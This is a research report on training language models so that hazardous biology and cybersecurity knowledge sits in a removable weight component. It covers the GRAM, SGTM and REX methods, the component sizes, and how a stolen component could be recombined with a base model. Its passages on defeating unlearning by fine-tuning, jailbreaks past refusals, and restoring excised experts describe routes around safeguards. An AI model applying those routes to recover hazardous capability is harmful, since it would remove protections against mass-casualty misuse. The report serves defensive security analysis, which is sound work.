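# Security risks of packaging hazardous AI capabilities into a detachable weight component

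## What is a detachable hazardous component, and why would anyone build one?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called its weights or parameters. During training, the developer has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce its errors. The weights store everything the model learns, from French grammar to network security. Ordinary training gives the developer almost no control over which weights store which knowledge, and the same weights usually serve many purposes.

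Since 2024, several research groups have tried to give developers control over one narrow class of model knowledge, the kind that gives real help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks. This report calls such knowledge a hazardous capability. The groups train models so that most of a hazardous capability sits in an identifiable set of weights, the component, which the developer can remove. The rest of the model, which runs without the component, is the base, and the two together are the full model. Deleting the component before release or use is called excision. The developer could release the base to the public and give approved users the full model. The developer would also have a fairly small set of numbers, of a kind that did not exist before, containing most of the hazardous capability and little else. It is an open question whether this makes theft a bigger or smaller problem.

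### What a stolen copy can do

A model's weights are stored in ordinary files. A model with 35 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 70 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's drive. Many companies keep the files on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Others publish the files, which makes the model open-weight. Either way, anyone who has the files and the code to run them can use, alter and copy the model without asking.

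This matters because much of what prevents misuse is outside the files. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists the usual safeguards: training the model to refuse harmful requests, and running classifiers, separate programs that screen what users send and what the model returns. Companies can also vet accounts and ban them. Classifiers and bans work because every request passes through the company's servers, which a thief running the model on their own machine would bypass.

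Refusal training is different because it changes the weights, so a copy of the weights includes it. But whoever holds the copy can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on new examples, and *Safin-1.5* (Zheng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that even one fine-tuning step can weaken a model's safety training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can remove the external safeguards from open-weight models once the weights are out. That point concerns deliberate release, but it also applies to theft, because a stolen copy also runs on hardware that the developer does not control.

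### The dual-use dilemma

If safeguards do not survive theft, developers could keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether, but most of it is dual-use, meaning that it also has legitimate uses. In virology, the standard example, what a researcher needs to know to create a vaccine overlaps with what a malicious actor would need to design a deadly pathogen, and the two can't be cleanly separated. In cybersecurity, a person who understands a flaw in a program can patch it or exploit it.

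In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) write that developers face an all-or-nothing choice. Deploying a model with advanced virology knowledge risks misuse, and withholding it forfeits the benefits. They want to control access to individual capabilities instead. A vetted biosecurity laboratory would get a model with advanced virology knowledge, everyone else would get the same model without it, and the two would perform alike on everything else. Companies already restrict some models to some customers. But Roland and colleagues note in a July 2026 post about their work that these restrictions apply to whole models and whole accounts, so a user gets either every capability or a model that is weaker across the board.

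### Why the existing tools leave a gap

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. A determined user may find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or structuring a request that gets past the refusal, and then has full access to that knowledge. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to make classifiers robust without also degrading the model's performance on harmless requests. Roland and colleagues add that developers must retune both the refusal training and the classifiers for every release. These weaknesses may be tolerable for a company that serves a model only from its own machines, but they are much less tolerable for one that wants to publish its weights or worries about losing them.

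Unlearning changes a finished model's weights to suppress knowledge it already has. One common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal signals towards a random direction when it reads hazardous text, while holding them steady on other text. But further training can restore much of the knowledge, even when that isn't its purpose. Jin and colleagues applied RMU to Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, and tested it on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice proxy for hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The model's score fell from 83.2% to 44.1%. They then fine-tuned it on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, with the life-science subsets removed, and the score rose to 78.3%. Roland and colleagues also saw knowledge return after using another method, MaxEnt, on a tiny model trained on children's stories. After unlearning, the model predicted the "forgotten" topics about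 as well as a normal model does 84% of the way through its training. Brief fine-tuning on those topics raised that figure to 98%.

Data filtering avoids the problem by removing hazardous text from the training data, so the model never learns it. Most researchers in this area treat it as the standard to match. It is not perfect. In the same children's-stories test, fine-tuning moved the filtered models from 78% to 87%, and Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery from any filtered model if an attacker has substantially more data or computing power than they allowed. The bigger objection is that filtering yields one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A developer who wants a version with virology for the biosecurity laboratory and a version without it for everyone else has to train two models from scratch, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Offering every combination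 of four sensitive subjects would take sixteen training runs.

### One training run, two models

A detachable component is an attempt to get nearly the robustness of filtering without repeated training runs. The developer trains once, on all the data, in a way that concentrates the hazardous capability in a removable part of the weights. The full model is the restricted version, and the developer removes the component to produce the public one. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities could be so entangled with general knowledge that no method separates them cleanly. A component is therefore better described as holding most of the hazardous capability than all of it, and the share it holds varies by method and subject.

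Researchers have built components in three ways, and the differences bear on security.

The first is a module trained in from the start. Roland and colleagues' paper describes one such method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer of the network, divided into one group per sensitive subject. During training, virology text always updates the virology group but updates the shared weights only some of the time, so knowledge of virology accumulates mostly in its own group. The module sits inside the model, and the developer can switch it on or off for a given deployment or delete it.

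REX (relocating into removable experts), the method of Jin and colleagues, starts instead from an already trained model. It relies on a common design called the mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many parallel blocks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5, for instance, has 256 experts per layer and runs eight at a time, along with one that is always on. REX adds new experts, trains the model so that hazardous knowledge moves into them, and then cuts them out. The developer keeps the removed experts and can put them back for later training or for approved users. Developers can use REX on models they already have, but because the base model once contained the hazardous knowledge, Jin and colleagues need a round of unlearning after the excision to deal with what remains.

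An adapter is a small add-on weight file that a developer trains on top of a fixed base model. People already widely use the most common kind, LoRA, to customise models for harmless purposes. To make a hazardous component this way, the developer trains the base on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains an adapter on the sensitive subject. The base never sees the hazardous text that the developer filtered out, and the component is a separate file from the start. Roland and colleagues compared adapters with GRAM and found the two about equally good in their main tests, though the adapters interfered with one another when several were active at once. A developer may therefore not need a new training method to make a hazardous component.

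### How far practice has gone

Detachable components had not been developed very far as of December 2026. Anthropic has said that GRAM is in none of its production models and that "we're not sure it ever will be." The largest model in the GRAM experiments had 5 billion parameters, and the researchers tested how well it predicted text, not what it could help a person do. Roland and colleagues do not yet know how well the separation holds up when a developer then trains the model to follow instructions, as every commercial developer does. They also think that building GRAM into a production system would take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid.

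Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese institute behind REX, went further in October 2026, when it described Safin-1.5, a 35-billion-parameter model with removable experts built in. Zheng and colleagues added 16 experts to the 256 already in each layer, and this one set holds both the biology and the cybersecurity knowledge. They describe a full model for authorised users and a public model without the removable experts' weights. They ran their safety tests on the public model, which scored 43.7% on the biology questions, compared with 82.6% for its predecessor, Safin-1.

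It is unclear whether anyone outside the laboratory has either form. The label "public" describes the excised model's intended use. In describing their method and results, Zheng and colleagues announce no download of that model and name no authorised users, and neither form appears to be available online. Safin-1.5 therefore shows that a laboratory can build removable experts into a complete model of moderate size, but it is weaker evidence that anyone is yet guarding such a component while customers use it.

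### A smaller target, or less to guard

Separation raises a worry about theft because it isolates the knowledge a thief would want. Stealing the virology in an ordinary model means taking the whole model, but the developer of a separated model has already sorted it from the rest and must keep a record of which weights hold it. Those weights are also a small share of the total. In an 800-million-parameter GRAM model, each module had about 49 million parameters, or some 6% of the size of the standard model. If the developer has published the base, which is what REX is for, the component is the only part left to steal. Jin and colleagues report that putting the experts back into one cleaned base, with no further training, raised its biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%. They ran the comparison to show that they had moved the knowledge rather than destroyed it, but a thief who had the experts and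 the matching public base could recombine them in the same way.

The opposing argument is that separation leaves the developer with fewer copies of the hazardous capability to protect. When a capability is spread throughout a model, it is on every server that answers ordinary customers and in every copy that staff use for unrelated projects. After separation, most of those machines could run just the base model, and the full model could run on a few machines that few people can access. Roland and colleagues invoke the principle of least privilege, the security rule that nobody should have more access than a task requires. They apply it to customers, but it applies equally to employees and servers. The benefit depends on the developer storing the component separately, because a GRAM model whose virology module is switched off but not deleted still has that module on the machine.

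Both arguments seem sound, and which one is stronger depends partly on what the developer would have done instead. Separation keeps the hazardous capability off most of the machines that would otherwise run the full model, but it creates a dangerous component that would not exist if the developer had filtered the training data and never trained the capability.

The GRAM and REX papers on separation methods do not discuss theft of the component, even in their appendices. In Roland and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker has a model without the module and tries to train the missing subject back in with 512 short passages of text. Jin and colleagues test ordinary fine-tuning, with no attacker. In both papers, the component stays safely with the developer.

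## How is hazardous knowledge moved into a removable part, and how small is that part?

The training method determines how much of the hazardous capability a component holds and how many gigabytes it takes up. A thief gains more from a component that holds more of the capability, and can move a smaller one more easily. The methods all control which weights each piece of training text can change.

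### Masks on learning

In ordinary training, after each prediction, the training program works backwards through the network to compute a gradient for every weight. The gradient gives the direction and size of the small change that would have reduced the error. The program changes all the weights at once, so the effects of a paragraph about viruses are spread throughout the network and mixed with those of every other paragraph.

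Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying the gradients in the backward step by a mask that depends on the text. The model learns as usual where the mask is one, but the text cannot change the weights behind the mask where it is zero. The forward step, in which the model makes its prediction, stays the same, so the whole network still helps to predict every sentence. If the mask for virology text is one in only a single region of the network and zero elsewhere, what the model learns from that text collects in that region, which the developer can later delete.

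The researchers first tried routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They added extra neurons to some layers, directed the training updates from stories that mentioned forests or trees to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, routing removed more of the topic than data filtering did. When they labelled all of them, filtering held up best against retraining. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this effect grew as they routed more text.

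In a larger test, on virology, Cloud and colleagues steered 20 tokens, among them "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", into 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting those neurons initially raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by 1.69 on the biology papers that accompany WMDP and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and tried to restore its biology knowledge by retraining it on two of the papers. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, but only 0.03 above it on web text. The biology gap was almost as large (0.17) when they excluded the 20 steered tokens from the calculation, so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in biology text.

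Cloud and colleagues propose an explanation they call absorption. Once training on labelled text has built a useful capability in one region of the model, the model also uses that region on similar unlabelled text. It then makes smaller errors on that text, so the rest of the model learns less from it. This matters because no developer can find every hazardous passage in a large training set. The whole model learns from any passage that a data filter misses, but with routing, much of what it learns from a missed passage may still end up in the removable region.

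### Practising without the part

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserve a small part of every layer for the target subject, consisting of 64 neurons and one of the layer's 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another. Training text labelled as being about the target subject can update only the reserved weights. Text labelled as harmless passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains all the weights as usual.

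The researchers tested SGTM on harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. In the first test, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the Spanish. To imitate a classifier that misses some of its targets, they put some of the Spanish in the unlabelled group. With a fifth of it hidden this way, about 144 million tokens, the finished model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. In effect, less than 1% of the hidden text had leaked into the base, compared with 100% by definition for data filtering. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish hidden, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

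The second stand-in for hazardous knowledge was biology, in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Articles on other subjects also contain biology, so a filter that drops only biology articles leaves some in. A filter that also drops articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment removes a lot of harmless knowledge. At any given level of general performance, SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did. SGTM needed about 5 to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

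Shilov and colleagues call these results a proof of concept. Their models were too small to give meaningful scores on tests such as WMDP, so they measured only how well the models predicted text.

### GRAM as a sum of switched modules

GRAM, which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, applies the same principle to several subjects at once. Each layer of a standard language model contains a large block of neurons. GRAM keeps this block as the core, and the extra neurons for each sensitive subject form a smaller block beside it, a tenth as wide as the core in the main experiment. The layer adds up their outputs:

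output = core(x) + a · virology(x) + b · cybersecurity(x) + c · nuclear physics(x) + d · specialised code(x)

Here x is the signal entering the layer, and a, b, c and d are switches, each set to one or zero. The core is always on. Setting a module's switch to zero in every layer removes that module from the calculation. During training, the labels on the text determine the switch settings, and afterwards the developer chooses them. The design has no router that learns where to send each token.

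The training program treats batches of sensitive and general text differently. On a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module predict the text together. The batch always updates the module, and in the main experiment it had a 50% chance of also updating the shared weights (the core, the attention layers and the vocabulary tables). A batch of general text always updates the shared weights. One time in five, the program also switches on and updates a randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work equally well with or without a module attached.

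The 50% setting is a trade-off. If virology text never changed the shared weights, the module would have to learn the subject on top of a base that had not adjusted to it, and the full model would be weaker at virology. If virology text always changed them, the base would learn more of the subject itself, and deleting the module would remove less. A GRAM developer therefore lets some sensitive text change the base to make the full model more useful to approved users. In SGTM, labelled target text never changes the weights outside the reserved part.

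### What GRAM removes

In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of the four sensitive subjects. For specialised code they used Lisp, which is rare enough to stand in for a company's private software.

They report the results as a compute ratio, because a raw loss is hard to interpret. They take an ordinary model trained on all the data and record its loss on virology throughout training. They then take the loss of the model under test and find the point at which the ordinary model had done equally well:

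compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to match the tested model ÷ training it needed to reach its own final loss

A ratio of 1 means the tested model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model does, and 0.6 means it does as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. On a removed subject, lower is better and the ideal is zero, but even models that never saw the subject score far above zero. In the children's-stories test, the filtered models' 78% was a ratio of 0.78, and GRAM scored 0.77 on topics whose modules were off. Much of predicting any story is predicting English, so the ratio overstates how much specialised knowledge remains, and it makes more sense to compare GRAM with filtering than with zero.

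In the 800-million-parameter models, GRAM roughly matched filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on the subjects it removed, with a fifth of the training compute. The LoRA adapters did as well only when every document had a correct label.

The results diverged when Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general text, so the base learned the sensitive subjects from it, and both methods scored 0.85 on removed subjects. GRAM, which switched on all its modules for unlabelled text and trained everything, scored 0.60. Absorption would explain the difference, but the researchers say they have not tested this directly.

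The half-labelled test may be the most important GRAM result for a real developer, because real labels are poor. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that, when set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, was right about only 44% of the documents it flagged. Using it as a filter would discard more than 8% of the training data. But the test may overstate how well GRAM would work in practice. Classifiers that use little compute tend to miss text whose danger depends on context, and a module may absorb such text less readily than text that resembles its labelled examples.

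Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell for filtering, LoRA and GRAM alike, while performance held up on general text and on virology, the subject they kept. They suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which carry over to any subject, while larger ones learn more virology-specific knowledge that other text cannot provide. The trend is encouraging, but the evidence for the largest models is thin. They trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion was inconsistent with the other results, which they attribute to its training settings. They have not checked whether the trend continues in the much larger models that leading developers sell.

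### REX moves knowledge that is already there

Gradient routing, SGTM and GRAM require training a model from scratch. REX (Jin et al., October 2026) starts with a trained model, so it has to extract the hazardous knowledge from that model's experts.

REX begins by copying experts. The researchers count how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text, subtract how often it picks that expert on general text, and take the eight experts in each layer with the largest difference. They add copies of these experts to the layer as new experts and scale down the originals, by half for Qwen3.5 and biology. At full strength, the originals would compete with the copies for hazardous text, but setting the originals to zero would badly damage the model's general ability.

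Training then continues with masks. Among the experts, these let hazardous text update only the new ones and general text only the original ones. On general text, the router also cannot select the new experts, so the original experts process it without them. Any biology knowledge left in the original experts is no longer reinforced and fades. For Qwen3.5 and biology, this stage used 164 million tokens of biology text and 109 million tokens of general web text, a tiny amount compared with the original training.

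At the same time, two penalties train the router. One applies when the new experts receive less than 75% of the routing weight on hazardous text, or more than 2% on general text. The other keeps the new experts out of the eight that the router selects for a token of general text. Across the three models that Jin and colleagues tested, the new experts' share of the routing weight on biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. On cybersecurity text, for which there was much less training material, it reached only 35–47%.

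Jin and colleagues' training settings for Qwen3.5 list a learning rate of zero for the copied experts at this stage, so the copies learned nothing. The separation came from the original experts forgetting and the router changing how it directed text. At this point the component was a set of slightly altered copies of experts that the ordinary model already favoured for biology text, and did not have biology knowledge concentrated in it.

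The researchers then remove the new experts and the router entries that lead to them. Finally, they apply a light round of the unlearning method RMU to the experts in three early layers of the remaining model.

### How much stays behind

Jin and colleagues measured the effects of the excision and the cleanup separately, and also ran the same cleanup on the original model with no excision. The table shows the percentage of WMDP questions each version answered correctly before any further training. The expected score from guessing is 25%.

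| Model and subject | Original | Excision only | Cleanup only | Excision and cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 62.9 | 41.6 | 32.4 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 64.3 | 33.3 | 29.6 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 43.2 | 31.8 | 28.2 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 45.1 | 30.9 | 26.3 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 48.1 | 30.9 | 29.4 |

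Excision alone leaves much of the hazardous knowledge in the model. Qwen3.5 originally scored 58 points above guessing on biology, and removing the experts cut that margin by 20 points, or about a third. On Gemma 4, it cut the margin by about a sixth. The unlearning step removes most of what remains, and unlearning without excision achieves most of the same total reduction in these scores. The main advantage of excision appears when somebody trains the model further.

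However, deleting the new experts did lower Intern-S2's biology score to 64%. When Jin and colleagues deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts, the score stayed at about 79%. Adding the new experts back to the cleaned base also restored most of the lost score. These results suggest that the new experts and the base each held enough of the knowledge to answer most of the questions, though the base did so less reliably. Unlearning then suppressed the base's share. A component can therefore hold nearly all of the knowledge even when the base still holds much of it.

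In *Safin-1.5*, one set of experts covers both biology and cybersecurity, so a single excision and cleanup lowers both scores. The cybersecurity score fell from 58.3% to 33.2%, and the biology score also fell. One set is simpler to manage than two, but anyone who obtains it has the hazardous knowledge in both subjects.

### How big the component is

Roland and colleagues publish the sizes of their modules. Jin and colleagues do not give a size for their experts, but the full name of the model they used, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, allows a good estimate. The model has about 35 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. The other 32 billion belong to the inactive experts, which are 248 of the 256 in each layer. Eight experts per layer therefore contain roughly 32 × 8 ÷ 248, or about 1 billion weights. Safin-1.5 builds on a model with the same published figures and adds 16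 experts per layer, so its component is about twice as large. For SGTM, the reserved heads and neurons make up at most a thirty-second of each layer, which sets an upper limit on the component's size.

| Component | Weights | Share of the model | File size at two bytes per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, 254-million-parameter model | under 8 million | under 3% of the original model, roughly | under 16 MB |
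| One GRAM module, 800-million-parameter model | 49.2 million | 6% | 98 MB |
| One GRAM module, 5-billion-parameter model | 351 million | 7% | 700 MB |
| REX experts, Qwen3.5 | about 1 billion | 3% | about 2 GB |
| REX experts, Safin-1.5 | about 2 billion | 6% | about 4 GB |

All of these files would fit on an ordinary memory stick. The full Qwen3.5 is about 70 GB, roughly 34 times the size of its component.

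Roland and colleagues chose these sizes in advance, so the sizes do not show how much room the knowledge needs. They fixed each module at a tenth of the core's neurons and gave their LoRA adapters the same number of weights. In a test on 100-million-parameter models, they also found that the component's form made little difference. Adapters trained with GRAM's rules behaved like GRAM modules, and small blocks of neurons behaved like adapters when trained the same way as adapters. A developer could probably choose whichever form is easiest to store.

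A component that is small relative to its model may still be a large file. If the share stayed between 3 and 7% in a model with a trillion weights, the component would have 30 to 70 billion weights and take up 60 to 140 GB, about the same as the whole of Qwen3.5 or more. Nobody has built one at that scale, and the share could be quite different.

### Knowledge that does not come apart

All of these methods face the problem of entanglement, where some harmful tasks depend on the same knowledge as harmless ones. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm whatever is entangled with it, and claim only that routing can plausibly improve the tradeoff between removing that capability and preserving others.

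Jin and colleagues report that excision in REX lowered Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by less than 3 points. That figure compares the base with the full model, whose score had already fallen during relocation. Compared with the original Qwen3.5, the biology version of the base fell by 5.2 points, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Most of the loss was in subjects close to the target. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions on MMLU but accounted for between 57 and 75% of the decline across the three models. The Intern-S2 base scored 68.2% on those ten subjects and 83.2% on everything else. With unlearning alone, Intern-S2 scored 85.8% on the ten subjects.

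Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that excision removes knowledge, whereas unlearning only stops the model from answering the test questions. That seems plausible. It also means that a medical student using the public model would get worse answers to ordinary questions, and that the component contains a lot of ordinary biology.

GRAM's virology module is broad because Roland and colleagues trained it on virology papers from a public archive of life-science literature without picking out the dangerous ones. A component can be no narrower than the labels that define it, so a developer who wanted to isolate only the dangerous part of virology would need labels that separate it from the rest.

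### Looking for the knowledge afterwards

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), of the AI company Reflection, tested whether existing methods can locate and delete the weights responsible for a dangerous capability after a model has been trained normally. They set three requirements: the method must remove the target capability from the finished model, the removal must survive an attacker who alters the weights, and neighbouring skills must stay intact. They used harmless targets, such as facts about film directors and the ability to program in Perl, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. None of the methods they tried met all three requirements.

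A low score on one kind of test does not establish that a model has lost the knowledge. After the researchers' deepest RMU edits, models did much worse at ranking the correct completion of a geography question. But when asked whether each candidate answer was right, one at a time, their yes-or-no probabilities still distinguished the correct answer every time. This matters for REX because its final step uses RMU, and Jin and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure how well it removed knowledge.

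Other failures look like entanglement. In one run that edited every layer, the share of Perl problems the model could solve fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps, leaving little room to stop at a chosen point. In three of five later runs, the model's skill at Bash, another programming language, suffered too much before Perl had fallen far enough. The same thing happened in all five new runs after the researchers added Bash to the material the model was supposed to keep. Edits to a single layer stopped cleanly, but the models regained at least half of their lost performance after training on eight examples.

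Proud and Fram also tried four methods that look for the weights or internal features behind a piece of knowledge and edit only those. None clearly beat edits made without such a search. The most selective of them lowered accuracy on film facts from 90% to between 66 and 70% before it began to lower accuracy on neighbouring facts.

Proud and Fram did not test GRAM or REX, so these results don't refute either method. If anything, they support GRAM's approach. Proud and Fram think the searches worked poorly partly because ordinary training scatters related ideas across shared weights, and they list routing during training as something to try next. The implications for REX are less clear. REX works on a finished model, but it creates a new place for the knowledge and retrains the model to use it, rather than searching for where the knowledge is already stored. The negative result applies most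 directly to the part of the removal that REX leaves to unlearning, which was a large part on the biology test.

### How clean the cut is today

Knowledge of a broad subject can fairly be called "cleanly separable" if the subject has decent labels and the developer trains the model from scratch, with up to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a GRAM module leaves a base that predicts the removed subject about as badly as a model that never saw it. When many labels are missing, the base predicts that subject even worse than a filtered model does, which is what the developer wants.

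The phrase is too strong for existing models at the scale of Qwen3.5. The component holds most of the measured hazardous knowledge, but the base scores low on that knowledge only after unlearning, which also removes some ordinary biology. The evidence about the component is also stronger than the evidence about the base. Putting the experts back shows directly what they contain, while a low score from the base could mean that the knowledge is absent or that the test failed to bring it out.

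Neither line of work has measured how much a model helps someone attempting something dangerous, which is what matters most. A serious attack involves many connected steps, and a base model without the specialised facts might still be good at planning, troubleshooting and reading papers. Shilov and colleagues expect that someone could get around the removal by pasting the missing information into a prompt, as people can with filtered models. A component that holds nearly all the virology facts could therefore hold a much smaller share of what makes the full model dangerous.

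## What is a stolen component worth?

A stolen component is worth the difference between what a thief can do with it and what the thief could have done without it. The component only works with a compatible base model, so its value depends on which base model the thief can get. A thief who has a suitable one could also try to train the missing capability back into it instead of stealing the component. The component is therefore worth no more to that thief than the money, data and skill the retraining would take.

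### Why a component needs its own base

A GRAM module or a set of REX experts cannot produce a word by itself. It has no vocabulary tables and no attention layers. In each layer it receives a signal that the base has computed, transforms it, and passes the result back to the base. Adapters work the same way. For each base weight matrix W that it modifies, LoRA trains two much thinner matrices, A and B, and the layer then computes

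output = Wx + BAx

where x is the incoming signal. The base produces x, and training fits A and B to the values of x that one particular base produces. On a base with different weights, as Dinh, Liu and colleagues explain in *GRAFT* (2026), the adapter receives inputs unlike those it learned from, so it no longer applies the correction it learned.

REX experts also depend on the base because a router has to choose them. Jin and colleagues store the experts together with the router entries that direct text to them. Those entries score the base's own signals, so in a different model the router might send the experts the wrong text or none. Even on the right base, the experts do only part of the computation. About a quarter to a third of the routing weight on biology text still went to the base's original experts, and all the attention layers belong to the base.

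### If the thief can get the matching base

A stolen component is worth most when the developer has published the matching base. The best direct evidence is a REX test on Qwen3.5. Putting the experts back raised the cleaned base's biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%, close to the original model's 83.2%. Developers usually give a base instruction training before release, which this one had not yet had. After 250 million tokens of that training, the public model scored 42.8% without the experts and 81.7% with them. The test after instruction training is closest to a real theft, because a thief would have the published model and the experts cut from it. The thief would need no biology texts or further training.

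Roland and colleagues found much the same with GRAM. As they gradually turned a module's switch from zero to one, the model's performance on the removed subject rose to about that of an ordinary model, and its performance on general text did not change.

Even if a component can restore a capability, it has value only if no comparable model with that capability is freely available. A thief would have no reason to steal the Qwen3.5 experts, because anyone can download the original open-weight model, which scores higher than the reassembled version. The components worth stealing would belong to developers whose models are well ahead of the open ones, or who know something that other developers do not.

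If the developer keeps the base model closed and only answers requests over the internet, someone who steals the component alone cannot run it. Access to the service doesn't help, because it returns text, and the component has to sit inside every layer of the network. The thief would have to steal the base as well. But the component does not expire, so the thief can keep it in case the developer publishes the base years later or somebody else steals it.

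Some bases fall in between, because the developer has not published them but many customers hold copies on their own servers or devices. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes how phone makers already ship a base model with the operating system and load harmless adapters on top of it. The base could leak from any of these holders. If each of 100 customers independently has a 1% chance of losing a copy in a given year, the chance that at least one copy gets out that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. When valuing the component, a developer with that many customers should probably treat the base as public.

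The copy of the base model also has to be the version the component was made for. Chen and colleagues count at least three changes to the model on Apple's devices in roughly the year to June 2026, and according to Apple's documentation, each adapter works with only one version. Frequent updates would therefore make a stolen component harder to use for someone who looks for the matching base model after it has been replaced, but not for someone who had already saved it.

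### If the thief has only a different model

Nobody seems to have published a test of a hazardous component attached to a later, updated version of its base. The closest evidence is a by-product of REX, in which Jin and colleagues saved the experts, ran their unlearning step on the rest of the model, and then put the unchanged experts back. Although the unlearning changed experts in only three early layers, the full model's biology score fell from 81.8% to 80.8% on Qwen3.5, from 76.2% to 71.0% on Gemma 4, and from 79.4% to 61.9% on Intern-S2. A light edit to the base can evidently make a component slightly or much less effective. But this edit targeted biology, so some of the loss may come from knowledge that unlearning suppressed in the base rather than from a poor fit between the base and the experts.

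Research on ordinary adapters covers larger changes to the base model. Chen and colleagues trained adapters to predict which of 15 tags each of 19 people would give to a film. They then copied the adapters from Qwen3-4B to a refreshed version with the same layers and vocabulary but further training. Average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and the refreshed model got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. A general adapter with no information about the person's tastes scored 44.5%, so the copied adapters kept about half of their benefit.

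How much the base model is retrained may matter less to an old adapter's performance than what it is retrained on. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) further trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order, and tested the same old adapter after each stage. The adapter always did worse than on its original base but better than no adapter. It did best after the news stage, even though the base had by then been retrained the longest. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because news is closer to Llama's original training data.

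A new generation of models is a much bigger obstacle. Qwen3.5 has fewer layers than Qwen3, and three quarters of its attention layers are of a different type, so an adapter trained on Qwen3 will not load. Between two generations of Microsoft's Phi models, Chen and colleagues could copy the parts of the adapter whose shapes still matched, which gained 0.3 percentage points. They also tried a published method for converting adapters between models, which they had to reimplement for this pair. The new model scored 8.9% with the converted adapter and 26.3% with no adapter, while the old model scored 57.0% with its own adapter.

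*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more optimistic result from moving adapters between the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families using only arithmetic on the weights, with no data or training. The transferred adapters improved on the plain models by an average of 0.85%, compared with 0.98% for adapters trained directly on the target model. These averages are close, but the tests covered school science and common sense, where even directly trained adapters hardly helped on average, so there was little to transfer. The largest benefit from direct training was on a common-sense test with Llama, where the trained adapter raised accuracy by 7.7% and the transferred one by 0.2%. On a set of harder science questions, the same model gained 3.6% from a trained adapter and 3.3% from a transferred one. These results are weak evidence that a large body of specialised knowledge would survive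 the move.

The reliable methods train a new adapter instead of moving the old one. *Trans-LoRA* (Wang, 2024) does this with synthetic training data. Chen and colleagues use the old base, with its adapter attached, as a teacher. It answers a set of prompts, and they train an adapter on the new base to give the same answers. Across three generation changes, the new model's accuracy ended between 0.3 points below and 1.9 points above the old model's. When they repeated this with a teacher that lacked the personal adapter, accuracy ended 10.6 to 15 points below the old model's. Dinh and colleagues start from the old adapter but then train it on data for the new task, and they say they do not aim to use it without such training.

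All of this training requires either data for the task or a working copy of the old base with its adapter. A thief with the data could train their own component, and a thief with the matching base can already use the stolen one. Research on adapter transfer currently offers little to someone who has neither. It matters more to someone with an old, weak base that fits the component, who could transfer the capability to a newer and more capable model. A developer therefore cannot assume that a stolen component loses its value when its matching base becomes obsolete.

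These adapters are tens of megabytes and capture a person's taste in films or headline style. Nobody appears to have tried to move anything like a GRAM module or a set of REX experts to another model. A component that holds knowledge of a whole subject may depend on its base model in many more ways, so these results may overstate how well it would transfer.

### What it takes to train the capability back in

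If the thief has the right base, the component is worth at most what it would cost to restore the capability by other means. The evidence suggests that this cost varies greatly with how the developer made the base.

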